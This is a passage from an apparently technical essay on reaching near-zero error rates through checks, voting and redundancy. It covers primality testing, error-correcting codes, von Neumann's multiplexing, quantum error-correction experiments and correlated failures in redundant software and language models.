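A single contest has no maximum length, which is a problem for an agent with a deadline. The formula also covers only two answers. For three or more, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* finds no known exact formula and assumes the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same answer. Under that assumption, the required lead, like the number of successive checks, grows with the logarithm of the number of acts. The total cost of n acts therefore grows in proportion to n × ln(n).

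### The Miller-Rabin primality test

All these calculations need a value for p or q, and usually someone has to estimate it from experience. The Miller-Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, is unusual because its miss rate has a proven upper limit.

To test an odd number N, the program writes N − 1 as an odd number m times a power of 2. It picks a random number b (the base) between 1 and N, raises it to the power m, and then squares the result repeatedly until it reaches b^(N−1), keeping only the remainder after division by N at each stage. If N is prime, the last remainder must be 1, by Fermat's little theorem, and the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and N − 1. So for a prime, the sequence of remainders either starts with 1 or contains N − 1 somewhere before the end. If it does neither, N is certainly composite (a product of smaller numbers).

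For N = 561, N − 1 is 35 × 16. With base 2, the remainders are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The last is 1, as it would be for a prime, but the 67 before the first 1 shows that 561 is composite (3 × 11 × 17). A simpler test that checked only the last remainder would miss this with every base that shares no factor with 561.

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that for any composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible bases reveal that it is composite. Some numbers come close to this minimum. For 2,000,436,751, which is 487 × 1,531 × 2,683, the share is 75.07%. Each round with a fresh random base therefore misses a composite number at most a quarter of the time, and the chance that 40 rounds all miss it is at most 4^-40, which is less than one in 10^24. A prime passes every round, so the test never labels a prime composite. Rabin remarked that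 even the error rate after 30 rounds, below one in 10^18, seemed small compared with the frequency of machine errors at the time.

#### Chosen numbers and predictable bases

Rabin's limit holds for every composite number, even one an opponent has picked to cause trouble, because the checker chooses the bases at random and the opponent can't control them. Measured miss rates and error rates are usually averages, so they give no such protection against inputs chosen to cause errors.

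Programmers can lose this advantage by relying on an average. Most composite numbers are much easier to expose than the worst ones, so a program that tests its own randomly generated candidates needs few rounds. The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, published by NIST, allows as few as two rounds for some 2,048-bit primes at a target error rate of 2^-100. But if somebody else supplies the number, two rounds guarantee only that the miss rate is at most 1/16. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) constructed 2,048-bit composite numbers that the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, in its default configuration, accepted as prime with probability 1/16, although the advertised figure was 2^-80.

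Predictable bases are worse still. Albrecht and colleagues found that another library, GNU GMP, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. They built a 1,024-bit composite number that always passed 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. Some other libraries drew their bases from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers could construct composite numbers that passed any number of rounds the user requested from those libraries.

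Repeating a deterministic check on the same act adds nothing, because it gives the same verdict each time. If one check misses errors at rate q, the miss rate after k repetitions is still q. For example, an accountant might check a table of numbers by its row and column totals. If someone adds 1 to two opposite corners of a rectangle in the table and subtracts 1 from the other two, every total stays the same, and adding up the totals again will not reveal the change. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that a standard checksum method for computer arithmetic misses infinitely many such errors, even in a table with two rows and two columns. A second check helps only if the agent tests something different, preferably something unpredictable.

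#### What the error rate means

A proven miss rate describes the procedure, but it is easy to misread as the chance that a particular answer is wrong. Fifty rounds of Rabin's primality test will wrongly call a composite number prime at most once in 2^100 applications on average, even if someone gives it the same number each time. Rabin called it nonsensical to say that a number that passes is prime with probability 1 − 2^-100, since the number either is prime or isn't.

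NIST gives a related warning that the chance of a composite number surviving the rounds differs from the chance that a survivor is composite. The second also depends on what share of the candidates were composite to begin with, which corresponds to the raw error rate p. Among random numbers of about 250 binary digits, roughly 172 are composite for every prime. If all of them were as hard to expose as Rabin's theorem allows, up to 172 × 4^-k composites would survive k rounds for each prime. In practice far fewer survive, because random composites are usually easy to expose. But a bounded agent whose drafts are nearly always wrong can't judge its final error rate from q and k alone.

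### Coding a whole message

Repetition is a wasteful way to protect information. Suppose someone sends a million-bit message over a line that has an independent 1% chance of flipping each bit (0 or 1), and wants a 99% chance that every bit arrives correctly. If the sender repeats each bit and the receiver takes the majority value, each bit needs 11 copies, or 11 million bits in all. A trillion-bit message would need 19 copies of each bit.

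Claude Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem shows that a sender can do much better by protecting the message as a whole. As Finnveden and colleagues explain, the sender can make the chance of error in a sufficiently long message arbitrarily small by increasing the amount transmitted by a small constant factor. On this line, the factor is about 1.09, so in principle a long message needs only slightly more than 9% extra, however long it gets.

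Repetition takes many extra bits because it protects each message bit separately, and among a million message bits, some will have far more of their copies flipped than average. Across the whole transmission, however, about 10,000 of every million bits sent will flip, and by the Chernoff bound a very different number is unlikely. The receiver only needs to work out which ones flipped. There are about 2^81,000 ways to choose 10,000 bits out of a million, so identifying the right set takes about 81,000 bits of information. This leaves about 919,000 of each million transmitted bits for the message itself.

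The Hamming code protects four message bits with three shared check bits. Each check bit records whether a different group of three message bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one of the seven bits flips, the combination of checks that fail shows which one it was. Sending each of the four message bits three times would also correct any single flip, but would take 12 bits instead of seven. Shannon's theorem does not provide a code that reaches the limit, but Finnveden and colleagues report that the best modern codes come close.

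An agent can use such codes for its memory and its messages. Its actions are harder to protect with codes, because a code only preserves information that was correct when the sender encoded it. For computation, the simplest method Finnveden and colleagues describe is to perform each part several times on different hardware and use the most common result, which again adds the logarithmic overhead of voting.

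### What can be checked

A check is useful only if the agent has the time and computing power to run it. Checking works best for acts that are much easier to verify than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm them. Computer scientists generally believe that many problems are like this. The conjecture that P does not equal NP is roughly that, for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

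A program can check a matrix product faster than any known method can compute it. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two tables with m rows and m columns in the ordinary way takes about m³ multiplications. The best known method takes time proportional to about m^2.37, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). In 1977, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found how to check a product in time proportional to m². To check whether A × B = C, the program picks a random column r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r.

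If C is wrong, each check misses the mistake at most half the time. Suppose the entry in row 3, column 5 is wrong. The difference between the two results in row 3 then includes the error in that entry multiplied by the fifth number in r. Whatever the other numbers in r are, at most one of the two possible values of the fifth number can make that difference zero, and the program picks 0 or 1 at random. With 27 independent rounds, the chance of missing the mistake every time is below one in 100 million. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, those rounds take about 8 billion multiplications, less than 1% of the trillion in the ordinary calculation.

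A weak computer can use checks of this sort to supervise a powerful, untrusted one. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a laptop verify the arithmetic of a large language model running on someone else's server. Most of that arithmetic multiplies a matrix by a single column, and Freivalds' check would take as long as the multiplication itself. Checking a few random entries of the result would take little computation but would usually miss a single wrong entry. The system therefore applies an error-correcting code, which spreads a single mistake over many entries, so that a small random sample is likely to catch it. It does the computationally intensive part of the encoding in advance. A laptop could then obtain 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from a model with 400 billion parameters, which it could not run on its own. The check establishes only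 that the server did the arithmetic correctly, so the model's answer may still be false.

A small change to the problem can rule out the fast check. In a "(min, +)" product, the program adds where it would normally multiply, and takes the smallest result where it would normally add. This can be used to find the cheapest journeys with one change. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) describes such a product as apparently much harder to check than an ordinary one. Freivalds' check uses the difference between the right answer and the claimed one, and taking a minimum discards the information this would need. A traveller can easily confirm that a journey costs the listed fare, but confirming that no cheaper journey exists may mean looking at all the others.

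Sometimes producing a right answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen when a question has many right answers, because the producer needs to find only one of them, while the checker must be able to tell any right answer from a wrong one. For example, it is easy to write a program that will stop, but no method can tell for every program whether it will.

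People and language models also find some facts easier to recognise than to recall, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it from a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this factual gap from the computational one. An agent can use recognition as a check, but no theorem limits its miss rate, so somebody has to measure it.

Many acts have no practical check. Confirming that a chess move is the best available can take as long as finding it, and a 20-year forecast can't be tested until the 20 years have passed. Voting may still help, since it requires only that the agent make repeated independent attempts and that the right answer come up more often than any wrong one. But each vote takes as much work as the act itself, and if the agent makes the same mistake every time, voting doesn't lower its error rate.

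## Checking with checkers that also fail

Every calculation so far assumes that the machinery that runs the checks and counts the votes never fails. But a real agent's vote counter is made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of the agent, and each part malfunctions with some probability g, the component error rate.

Suppose an agent takes 37 votes on each act, enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in 100 million, and a single switch then carries out the result. If the switch malfunctions once in 1,000 operations, the agent errs about once in 1,000 acts, and more votes won't help. In his 1952 lectures, von Neumann stated this limit in general form. Any output comes directly from one last part, so it can't be more reliable than that part, and e can't fall below g. A second switch that checks the first only becomes the last part in its place. (The philosopher David Hume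 described a similar regress in people's checks on their own judgement.)

Von Neumann overcame the limit in two stages. He first showed that redundancy can stop errors from building up over a long computation, although the error rate stays above g. He then spread each signal over many wires, so that no single part produces the output.

### Majority votes by unreliable parts

The basic part in the first stage has three input wires and one output wire. Each wire is either on or off, and the output should match at least two of the inputs. The part malfunctions with probability g and gives the opposite output.

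Suppose all three inputs should carry the same signal, and each is independently wrong with chance x. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3x² − 2x³. The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the part works properly, or if most inputs are right and the part malfunctions. (If both go wrong, the two errors cancel.) Adding these chances gives:

new error rate = g + (1 − 2g)(3x² − 2x³)

For example, if g is 1% and each input is wrong 20% of the time, the output is wrong 11.2% of the time. If three independent copies of that output feed another vote, and this repeats, the error rate falls to 4.4%, then 1.6%, then 1.07%, and settles at 1.03%.

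To find where the error rate settles, von Neumann set the new rate equal to the old one. One solution is always one half. The other two are:

x = ½ × (1 ± √((1 − 6g)/(1 − 2g)))

The smaller of these is about g + 3g², and any error rate below one half, even 49%, moves towards it. The larger is one minus the smaller, and any error rate above one half moves towards it.

Both of these solutions disappear when g reaches 1/6. A vote by perfect parts multiplies the margin by which the error rate is below one half by at most 1.5, and malfunctions then multiply that margin by 1 − 2g. At g = 1/6 the second factor is 2/3, which cancels the largest possible gain, so the margin can only shrink. With parts that fail 20% of the time, a signal that starts out 99% right has error rates of 20%, 26%, 30% and 33% after successive votes, and the rate eventually approaches 50%. The 1/6 limit applies to parts with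 three inputs. A vote among five wires multiplies the margin by up to 1.875, which raises the limit to about 23%.

### Protecting a whole computation

A computer has to combine different signals as well as vote on copies of the same one. When a part combines three different signals, there are no correct copies to outvote a wrong one, and the chance of a wrong output can be as high as g + 3x. Errors therefore build up from one layer of parts to the next.

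Von Neumann's remedy was to vote before every layer. He built three copies of everything up to that layer, took a majority vote on each of their outputs, and fed the results into the parts that do the next step. If each output has a chance x of being wrong, the vote lowers this to the rate in the formula above, and the next step then triples it and adds g. The errors stay under control if the resulting rate is no larger than x, which is possible only if g is below 0.73%. At that threshold, the error rate settles at 6%. With parts that fail 0.41% of the time, it settles at about 2%. Voting more than once per layer would relax the 0.73% requirement, but the limit of 1/6 would remain.

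The three copies must be separate all the way back to the original inputs, or their errors would not be independent. Each extra layer therefore triples the size of the machine. A computation 160 layers deep would multiply the number of parts by about 2 × 10^76, which von Neumann estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

Even that machine would be far from effectively perfect. Its error rate is always more than four times g, so an agent built this way from parts that fail 0.41% of the time would exceed a 1% error budget on its first act.

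### Multiplexing

In the second stage, which von Neumann called multiplexing, a bundle of many wires carries each signal. In his final design, the bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The last-part limit no longer applies, because a single faulty part affects only one wire.

To compute with bundles, the machine uses a row of ordinary parts, each taking one wire from every input bundle. This tends to increase the share of wrong wires. Suppose three bundles of five wires feed a row of majority parts. Two bundles have four wires on, and the third has none on. The output should be "yes", but if the wrong wires in the first two bundles go to different parts, both parts give the wrong output, and only three of the five output wires are on. The share of wrong wires has doubled from one fifth to two fifths,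 and a few more steps like this would destroy the signal.

A restoring stage therefore follows each step. It splits every wire into three, shuffles them, and sends them in groups of three to a row of majority parts. If a share x of the wires is wrong, about 3x² − 2x³ of the outputs will be wrong, plus a few from new malfunctions. For example, a bundle with 7% of its wires wrong comes out with 1.4% wrong, not counting new malfunctions.

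The formula is the same as before, but x is now the share of wires in the bundle that are wrong, rather than the chance that a single wire is wrong. Malfunctions keep a share of about g wrong at any time, which does no harm. A step fails only if so many parts malfunction together that the share of wrong wires passes 7%, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the bundle grows. The restoring parts need no checkers of their own because they remove errors faster than they add them.

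The shuffle matters because the three copies of a split wire are always in the same state. If all three went to the same majority part, a wrong wire would stay wrong. Loops make this worse, since a mistake can return to the part that made it and persist indefinitely. Von Neumann suggested writing each wire's number in binary and moving the last digit to the front, but he did not prove that this or any other particular shuffle was good enough. He conjectured that the number of wires would then need to grow only with the logarithm of the ratio of the running time to the acceptable chance of error.

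#### How many wires it takes

For his full calculation, von Neumann used a simpler basic part, whose output is off only when both of its inputs are on. The limit on g is then 1.07%. If parts fail more often than this, adding wires to each bundle cannot bring the risk of a malfunction below a fixed level. He calculated the risk for g = 0.5%. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, found an error in one of the printed formulas and added a recalculated column to the table.

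| Wires per bundle | Chance of malfunction per step, original | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 | 3.0 × 10^-2 |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 3.1 × 10^-3 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 6.1 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 2.9 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 9.2 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 5.5 × 10^-23 |

Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds, that should average 8 hours between errors. The tubes perform 1.4 × 10^13 operations in that time, so each operation may have a failure probability of about 7 × 10^-14. Using the original column, he calculated that each bundle needs 14,000 wires. He wrote that 25% more wires would reduce the failure probability to 4.5 × 10^-17, a 1,600-fold improvement. On the recalculated figures, each bundle needs about 14,300 wires, and going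 from 14,000 to 17,500 makes the computer roughly 900 times more reliable.

A machine that averages one error every 8 hours has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in that time, so it is not effectively perfect. By the recalculated formula, reducing that chance to 1% takes only about 16,600 wires per bundle. Most of those wires are needed to make the machine reliable at all, and making it more reliable after that takes relatively few more.

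The method still requires an enormous number of parts. Each part of the original design becomes three rows of parts, one to compute and two to restore the signal, so the 2,500 tubes would become more than 100 million. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the technology of 1952, but not necessarily unreasonable for nerve cells. He estimated that a brain working this way would need bundles of about 28,000 fibres to go 10,000 years between serious errors, and still about 23,000 to go six months. But he doubted that real nervous systems follow such a rigid plan, and pointed out that they seem to combine digital and analogue signals.

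Multiplexing also has to continue all the way to the final action. If a bundle ends in a single switch, the error rate can't fall below the switch's own. A muscle avoids this problem because many fibres pull together, so a few idle ones make little difference. A payments program has the problem if it sends each transfer through one unprotected component.

### How much redundancy is unavoidable

The size of von Neumann's bundles grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, as the number of votes did with a perfect vote counter. Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov gave a rigorous version of this result in 1977, and Nicholas Pippenger replaced the random shuffles with an explicit design in 1985.

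For some tasks, no design can do much better. Consider a machine that reports whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the right answer. If m parts read a bit and each fails with probability g, they all fail together with probability of about g^m, and the machine then behaves as if the bit had the opposite value. If the string has a million bits, parts fail 0.5% of the time, and the machine may be wrong at most 1% of the time, at least four parts must read each bit. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. Pippenger, George Stamoulis and John Tsitsiklis published a correct proof of this lower bound in 1991, after finding a flaw in an earlier proof by Dobrushin and Ortyukov.

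Pippenger showed, however, that almost all functions of a given number of bits need only a constant-factor increase in circuit size rather than a logarithmic one. Most such functions need an enormous circuit even with perfect parts, so reading each input several times adds little to the total.

Storing information reliably takes less redundancy than computing with it reliably. In 1968, Michael Taylor showed that a memory built entirely from unreliable parts, including the ones that correct its errors, can keep data reliably with a fixed number of parts per stored bit. His design protects each block of bits with a code whose checks each involve only a few bits. Each check therefore needs few parts and has few ways to fail, and a faulty check can damage only a small part of the block before other checks correct the damage.

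These designs assume that the wiring is sound. Gács (1986) dropped that assumption by studying a row of identical cells that each update their state based on their neighbours' states. The organisation of the row's error correction is stored only in the cells' states, so errors can damage it too. Gács made groups of cells simulate single larger cells, groups of those simulate still larger ones, and so on. Each level repairs damage too extensive for the level below. If the error rate per cell is small enough, the row can carry out arbitrarily long computations. Gács also stressed that stored information decays everywhere in such a machine and "must be actively maintained". An agent that checked its memory only when it needed a fact might find too many errors to correct.

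### Quantum error correction

Modern quantum computers face much the same problem as von Neumann's vacuum tubes. According to Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the best machines had only recently managed two-qubit operations that work 99.9% of the time, while many applications need error rates below one in 10 billion. (A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit.)

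A quantum error-correcting code spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The computer cannot simply copy the qubit and take a vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a state generally disturbs it. It measures only certain joint properties of small groups of qubits, such as whether the number of ones in a group is odd or even, which do not reveal the state of the logical qubit. A conventional program called a decoder infers from the results which errors probably occurred. The measurements are unreliable too, so the computer repeats them in cycles and the decoder compares the results over time.

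Adding redundancy also adds parts that can fail. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) explains that more physical qubits let a code correct more errors but also increase the number of errors to expect. By the threshold theorem, the first effect outweighs the second if g is below a certain value.

Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, outlines a proof. Replace each operation with a small circuit that performs it on encoded qubits and then corrects errors, designed so that no single fault can ruin the result. The circuit fails only if at least two faults occur. If it contains A pairs of places where faults could do this, its chance of failing is at most about A × g², which is smaller than g as long as g is below 1/A. That value is the threshold, t. The designer can then replace every operation inside the small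 circuit with another such circuit, and repeat this. After j levels:

error rate = t × (g/t)^(2^j)

If the threshold is 1% and g is 0.1%, the error rate falls to one in 10,000 after one level, one in a million after two, and one in 10 billion after three. If g is above the threshold, each level raises the error rate.

For a fixed error budget, a computation of n operations then needs a circuit that is larger by a factor of only some power of the logarithm of n. According to Preskill, the theorem requires a computer that can perform many operations at once and has a supply of fresh qubits. Faults need not be fully independent, but the chance that any particular set of r operations all fail must be at most g^r. Other assumptions, such as fast measurements and an accurate conventional computer to run the decoder, are convenient but not necessary.

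In 1996, the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum computer "the experimenter's nightmare" and thought that error correction would become extremely difficult beyond a few operations. The theorem alone could not refute them, because it does not show that anyone can build parts with error rates below the threshold.

#### Crossing the threshold

Google's 2024 experiment was the first to show clearly that a quantum processor had done so. It used the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid. The code's size is measured by its distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. In theory, each increase of 2 in the distance divides the logical qubit's error rate by about t/g.

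On a 105-qubit chip called Willow, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 with each such increase, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. This logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. When the researchers deliberately added errors, the larger codes stopped outperforming the smaller ones once about 20% of the checks indicated an error.

In October 2026, Lavasani and colleagues reported a much larger improvement on Helios, a computer made by Quantinuum that uses charged atoms as qubits. They used a different code, the colour code, and the error rate fell by a factor of about 12 at each step. The table compares the two experiments. The Google figures for distances 3 and 5 are approximate, calculated from the factor of 2.14.

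| Code distance | Google surface code, 2024 | Quantinuum colour code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0.66% per cycle | 0.055% per cycle |
| 5 | about 0.31% per cycle | 0.0038% per cycle |
| 7 | 0.143% per cycle | 0.0005% per cycle |

Hughes (2026) called the last figure a record low in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. It is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be almost twice as high. If a total error probability of up to 1% is acceptable, Google's largest code could run for six cycles and Quantinuum's for about 2,000.

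Being far below the threshold helps large codes most. Google estimated that reaching an error rate of one in a million with its 2024 hardware would take a distance-27 code, which uses 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Halving the physical error rate would make that code about 10,000 times more reliable, because it takes 14 errors to make it fail and each would be half as likely.

These figures are for storing a qubit, and computing with it is harder. Lavasani and colleagues measured an error rate of about 0.007% for two-qubit logical operations at distance 5, but Helios had too few qubits for distance 7. In *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), simulations of three basic logical operations showed that current hardware is close to the threshold, where larger codes offer little clear benefit. Halving the physical error rates made the larger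 codes clearly better.

Some operations also require "magic states", which the computer prepares and verifies before applying them to the data, using each only once. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that Google had shown a new way to prepare these states on Willow. The method cut errors in the states about 40-fold, to roughly one in 10,000, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google cuts quantum error rate 40-fold with magic state technique*.

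This is still far from what useful quantum computing requires. In late October 2026, Preskill said that existing machines could perform thousands of two-qubit operations and that the goal was billions or trillions.

#### Bursts that larger codes cannot remove

According to the threshold theorem, error rates can be made as small as desired, though not zero, but experiments have found floors. Google has looked for them using repetition codes, which correct only one of the two basic kinds of quantum error and so reach very low error rates with few qubits. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) describes a floor of about one error per million cycles on an earlier chip, caused by a high-energy event such as a cosmic ray strike.

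Google redesigned the junctions in its qubits to resist such events, and the 2024 experiment reached a much lower error floor. With codes of up to distance 29, the error rate fell steadily until about distance 15, then levelled off at around 10^-10 per cycle. In 20 billion cycles, the researchers recorded six large bursts, about one an hour, each affecting roughly 30 neighbouring qubits. Each cycle takes 1.1 microseconds, so at an error rate of 10^-10 the chance of an error would reach 1% in less than two minutes.

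Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, offer a plausible explanation. Radiation that hits the chip breaks up pairs of electrons in the superconducting metal. The redesigned junctions mostly stop the resulting particles from crossing and disrupting the qubits directly. But the particles still shift the qubits' frequencies for about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand cycles, which causes errors in many qubits at once. The team shortened these bursts to about 10 microseconds by adding control pulses that cancel slow frequency shifts. This worked for a repetition code but may not carry over directly to other codes.

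Bursts like these break the condition that r particular faults occur together with a chance of at most g^r. *Rare Events and Griffiths Phases in Topological Quantum Error Correction* (2024) analyses rare events that briefly raise the error rate across an entire code. A repetition code fails more often under such events but keeps its threshold. The toric code, a close relative of the surface code, loses its threshold if the error rate during the events exceeds the usual limit. Making the code larger then no longer makes failures as rare as the designer wants.

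Checks can also fail repeatedly for the same reason. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (Google, November 2026) reports how well repeated faulty measurements could establish a single fact whose correct value was known in advance. Each of the first ten or so rounds of measurement roughly halved the chance of a wrong answer, but each later round divided it by only about 1.1. The main cause of this slowdown was heat, which occasionally pushed a qubit into a state that the normal correction process does not clear. The qubit then corrupted the checks around it for many rounds, so repeating those checks mostly repeated the same mistake.

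The researchers reduced the problem with a "walking" circuit, in which qubits regularly swap roles so that none goes long without a reset. After 60 cycles, the chance of a wrong answer was at most 3.2 in 100 million, about a hundredth of its level with the standard circuit. Radiation bursts limited further improvement. In a separate analysis of recorded data, stopping as soon as the decoder was confident enough would have cut errors by 38% and time by 34%, compared with the best fixed number of cycles. Stopping this way helps for the same reason as voting until one answer leads.

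## Errors that strike every copy or check at once

The formula p × q^k holds only if each check has an independent chance of catching every wrong act. But some errors escape all the checks for the same reason. A payments program might run six checks on each payment, but if all six look up the supplier's account number in the same corrupted file, they will all approve the same wrong payment. The corrupted file is a common cause, a single event or flaw that makes several copies or checks fail together. The radiation bursts that hit Google's quantum memories are another example.

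Suppose that a share b of wrong acts gets past every check, however many there are. The final error rate can't then fall below the error floor:

error floor = b × p

If the raw error rate and b are both 1%, the floor is about 100 errors per million acts. The table assumes that each check independently misses 10% of the remaining wrong acts.

| Checks per act | Errors in a million acts, no common cause | Errors in a million acts, b = 1% |
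|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 100 |

With an error budget of 1%, the agent could perform only about 100 acts at this floor. To perform a million acts within the same budget, b would have to be below one in a million.

Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. Each would miss 10.9% of errors, and anyone who assumed the checks were independent would expect six of them to leave about 0.017 errors in a million acts. The true number would be roughly 6,000 times higher.

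### Effective votes

The same problem affects voting. A common measure of dependence is r, the average correlation between the errors of two votes. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses it to calculate how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

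Eight votes with r = 0.3 count as 2.6, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/r, or 3.3.

The formula compares variances in the share of wrong votes, which differs from case to case. Averaging N votes divides the variance of a single vote by N if the votes are independent, but only by the number of effective votes if they are correlated. The formula is useful for judging how noisy an average is, but it doesn't give the error floor.

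Two groups of voters can have the same number of effective votes and very different floors. In one group, each vote is wrong 37% of the time on the hardest 27% of cases and always right on the rest. In the other, every vote is wrong on 3.2% of cases, and each vote is wrong 7% of the time on the rest. In both groups, votes are wrong 10% of the time overall and r is 0.3. But with enough votes, the first group will almost never choose the wrong answer, while the second will still choose it on 3.2% of cases.

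If votes on yes-or-no questions are independent once the case is fixed, the majority's error rate levels off as votes are added. It settles at the share of cases on which a single vote is more often wrong than right, plus half the share of cases on which a single vote is right exactly half the time.

### The Eckhardt-Lee model

This rule comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs from the same specification and a computer takes the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how much this could help if the vote counter never failed. They measured the difficulty of each possible input by θ (theta), the share of all the programs programmers might write that would fail on it.

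They assumed that the versions in use were a random sample from all those programs, so that nothing connected one team's mistakes with another's. The chance that two versions both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ², which equals:

p² + the variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate of a single version. If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be p² alone. That happens only if every input is equally hard. Versions written by teams that never communicate will still tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

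In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the others causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion by majority vote takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Adding programs keeps lowering the failure rate toward zero in this example, because no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. In another example, a few inputs cause at least half of the programs to fail, and the failure rate never falls below 5 in a million. In a third, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs and then rises, because adding more makes a wrong majority more likely on the hardest inputs.

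Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions for illustration, since hardly any data existed on how θ varies in real software.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, producing 241 yes-or-no results along the way. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

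Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of these programs. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs, as one would expect if certain inputs are inherently hard to handle.

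Voting still cut the average failure rate about 17-fold, from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for groups of three. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed only about once in a million inputs. No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Strongly dependent failures therefore don't always set a high floor on the error rate.

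The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avižienis (who co-wrote the taxonomy of failures discussed earlier) and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process on a small problem, with too little testing and no strict rules to keep programmers apart. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

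In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They said they had isolated their programmers as strictly as the critics had, and some had worked 3,000 miles apart. In their latest experiment, the critics had counted identical faults but not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, which involved one of the critics and used methods close to theirs, had also found that failures were not independent.

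The reply is convincing on independence, but the critics' objection about scale was reasonable. The programs averaged 554 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that N-version programming was useless.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they probably share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Combining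 the best models is therefore less likely to achieve effective perfection than it would be if their errors were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

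Differences in the models' accuracy explain part of this result. The vote gave the weakest models as much weight as the best, though it still did much better than the average model, which scored about 75%. But if errors had been independent, 15 models with 75% accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group as a whole has the knowledge to answer, but with 15 models and four options, some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

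Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimate what an unlimited number of votes could achieve. In their simplest model, each vote depends on a score with a part that all voters share and a private part, both following a bell curve. If ρ (rho) is the shared part's contribution to the variance and p is below one half:

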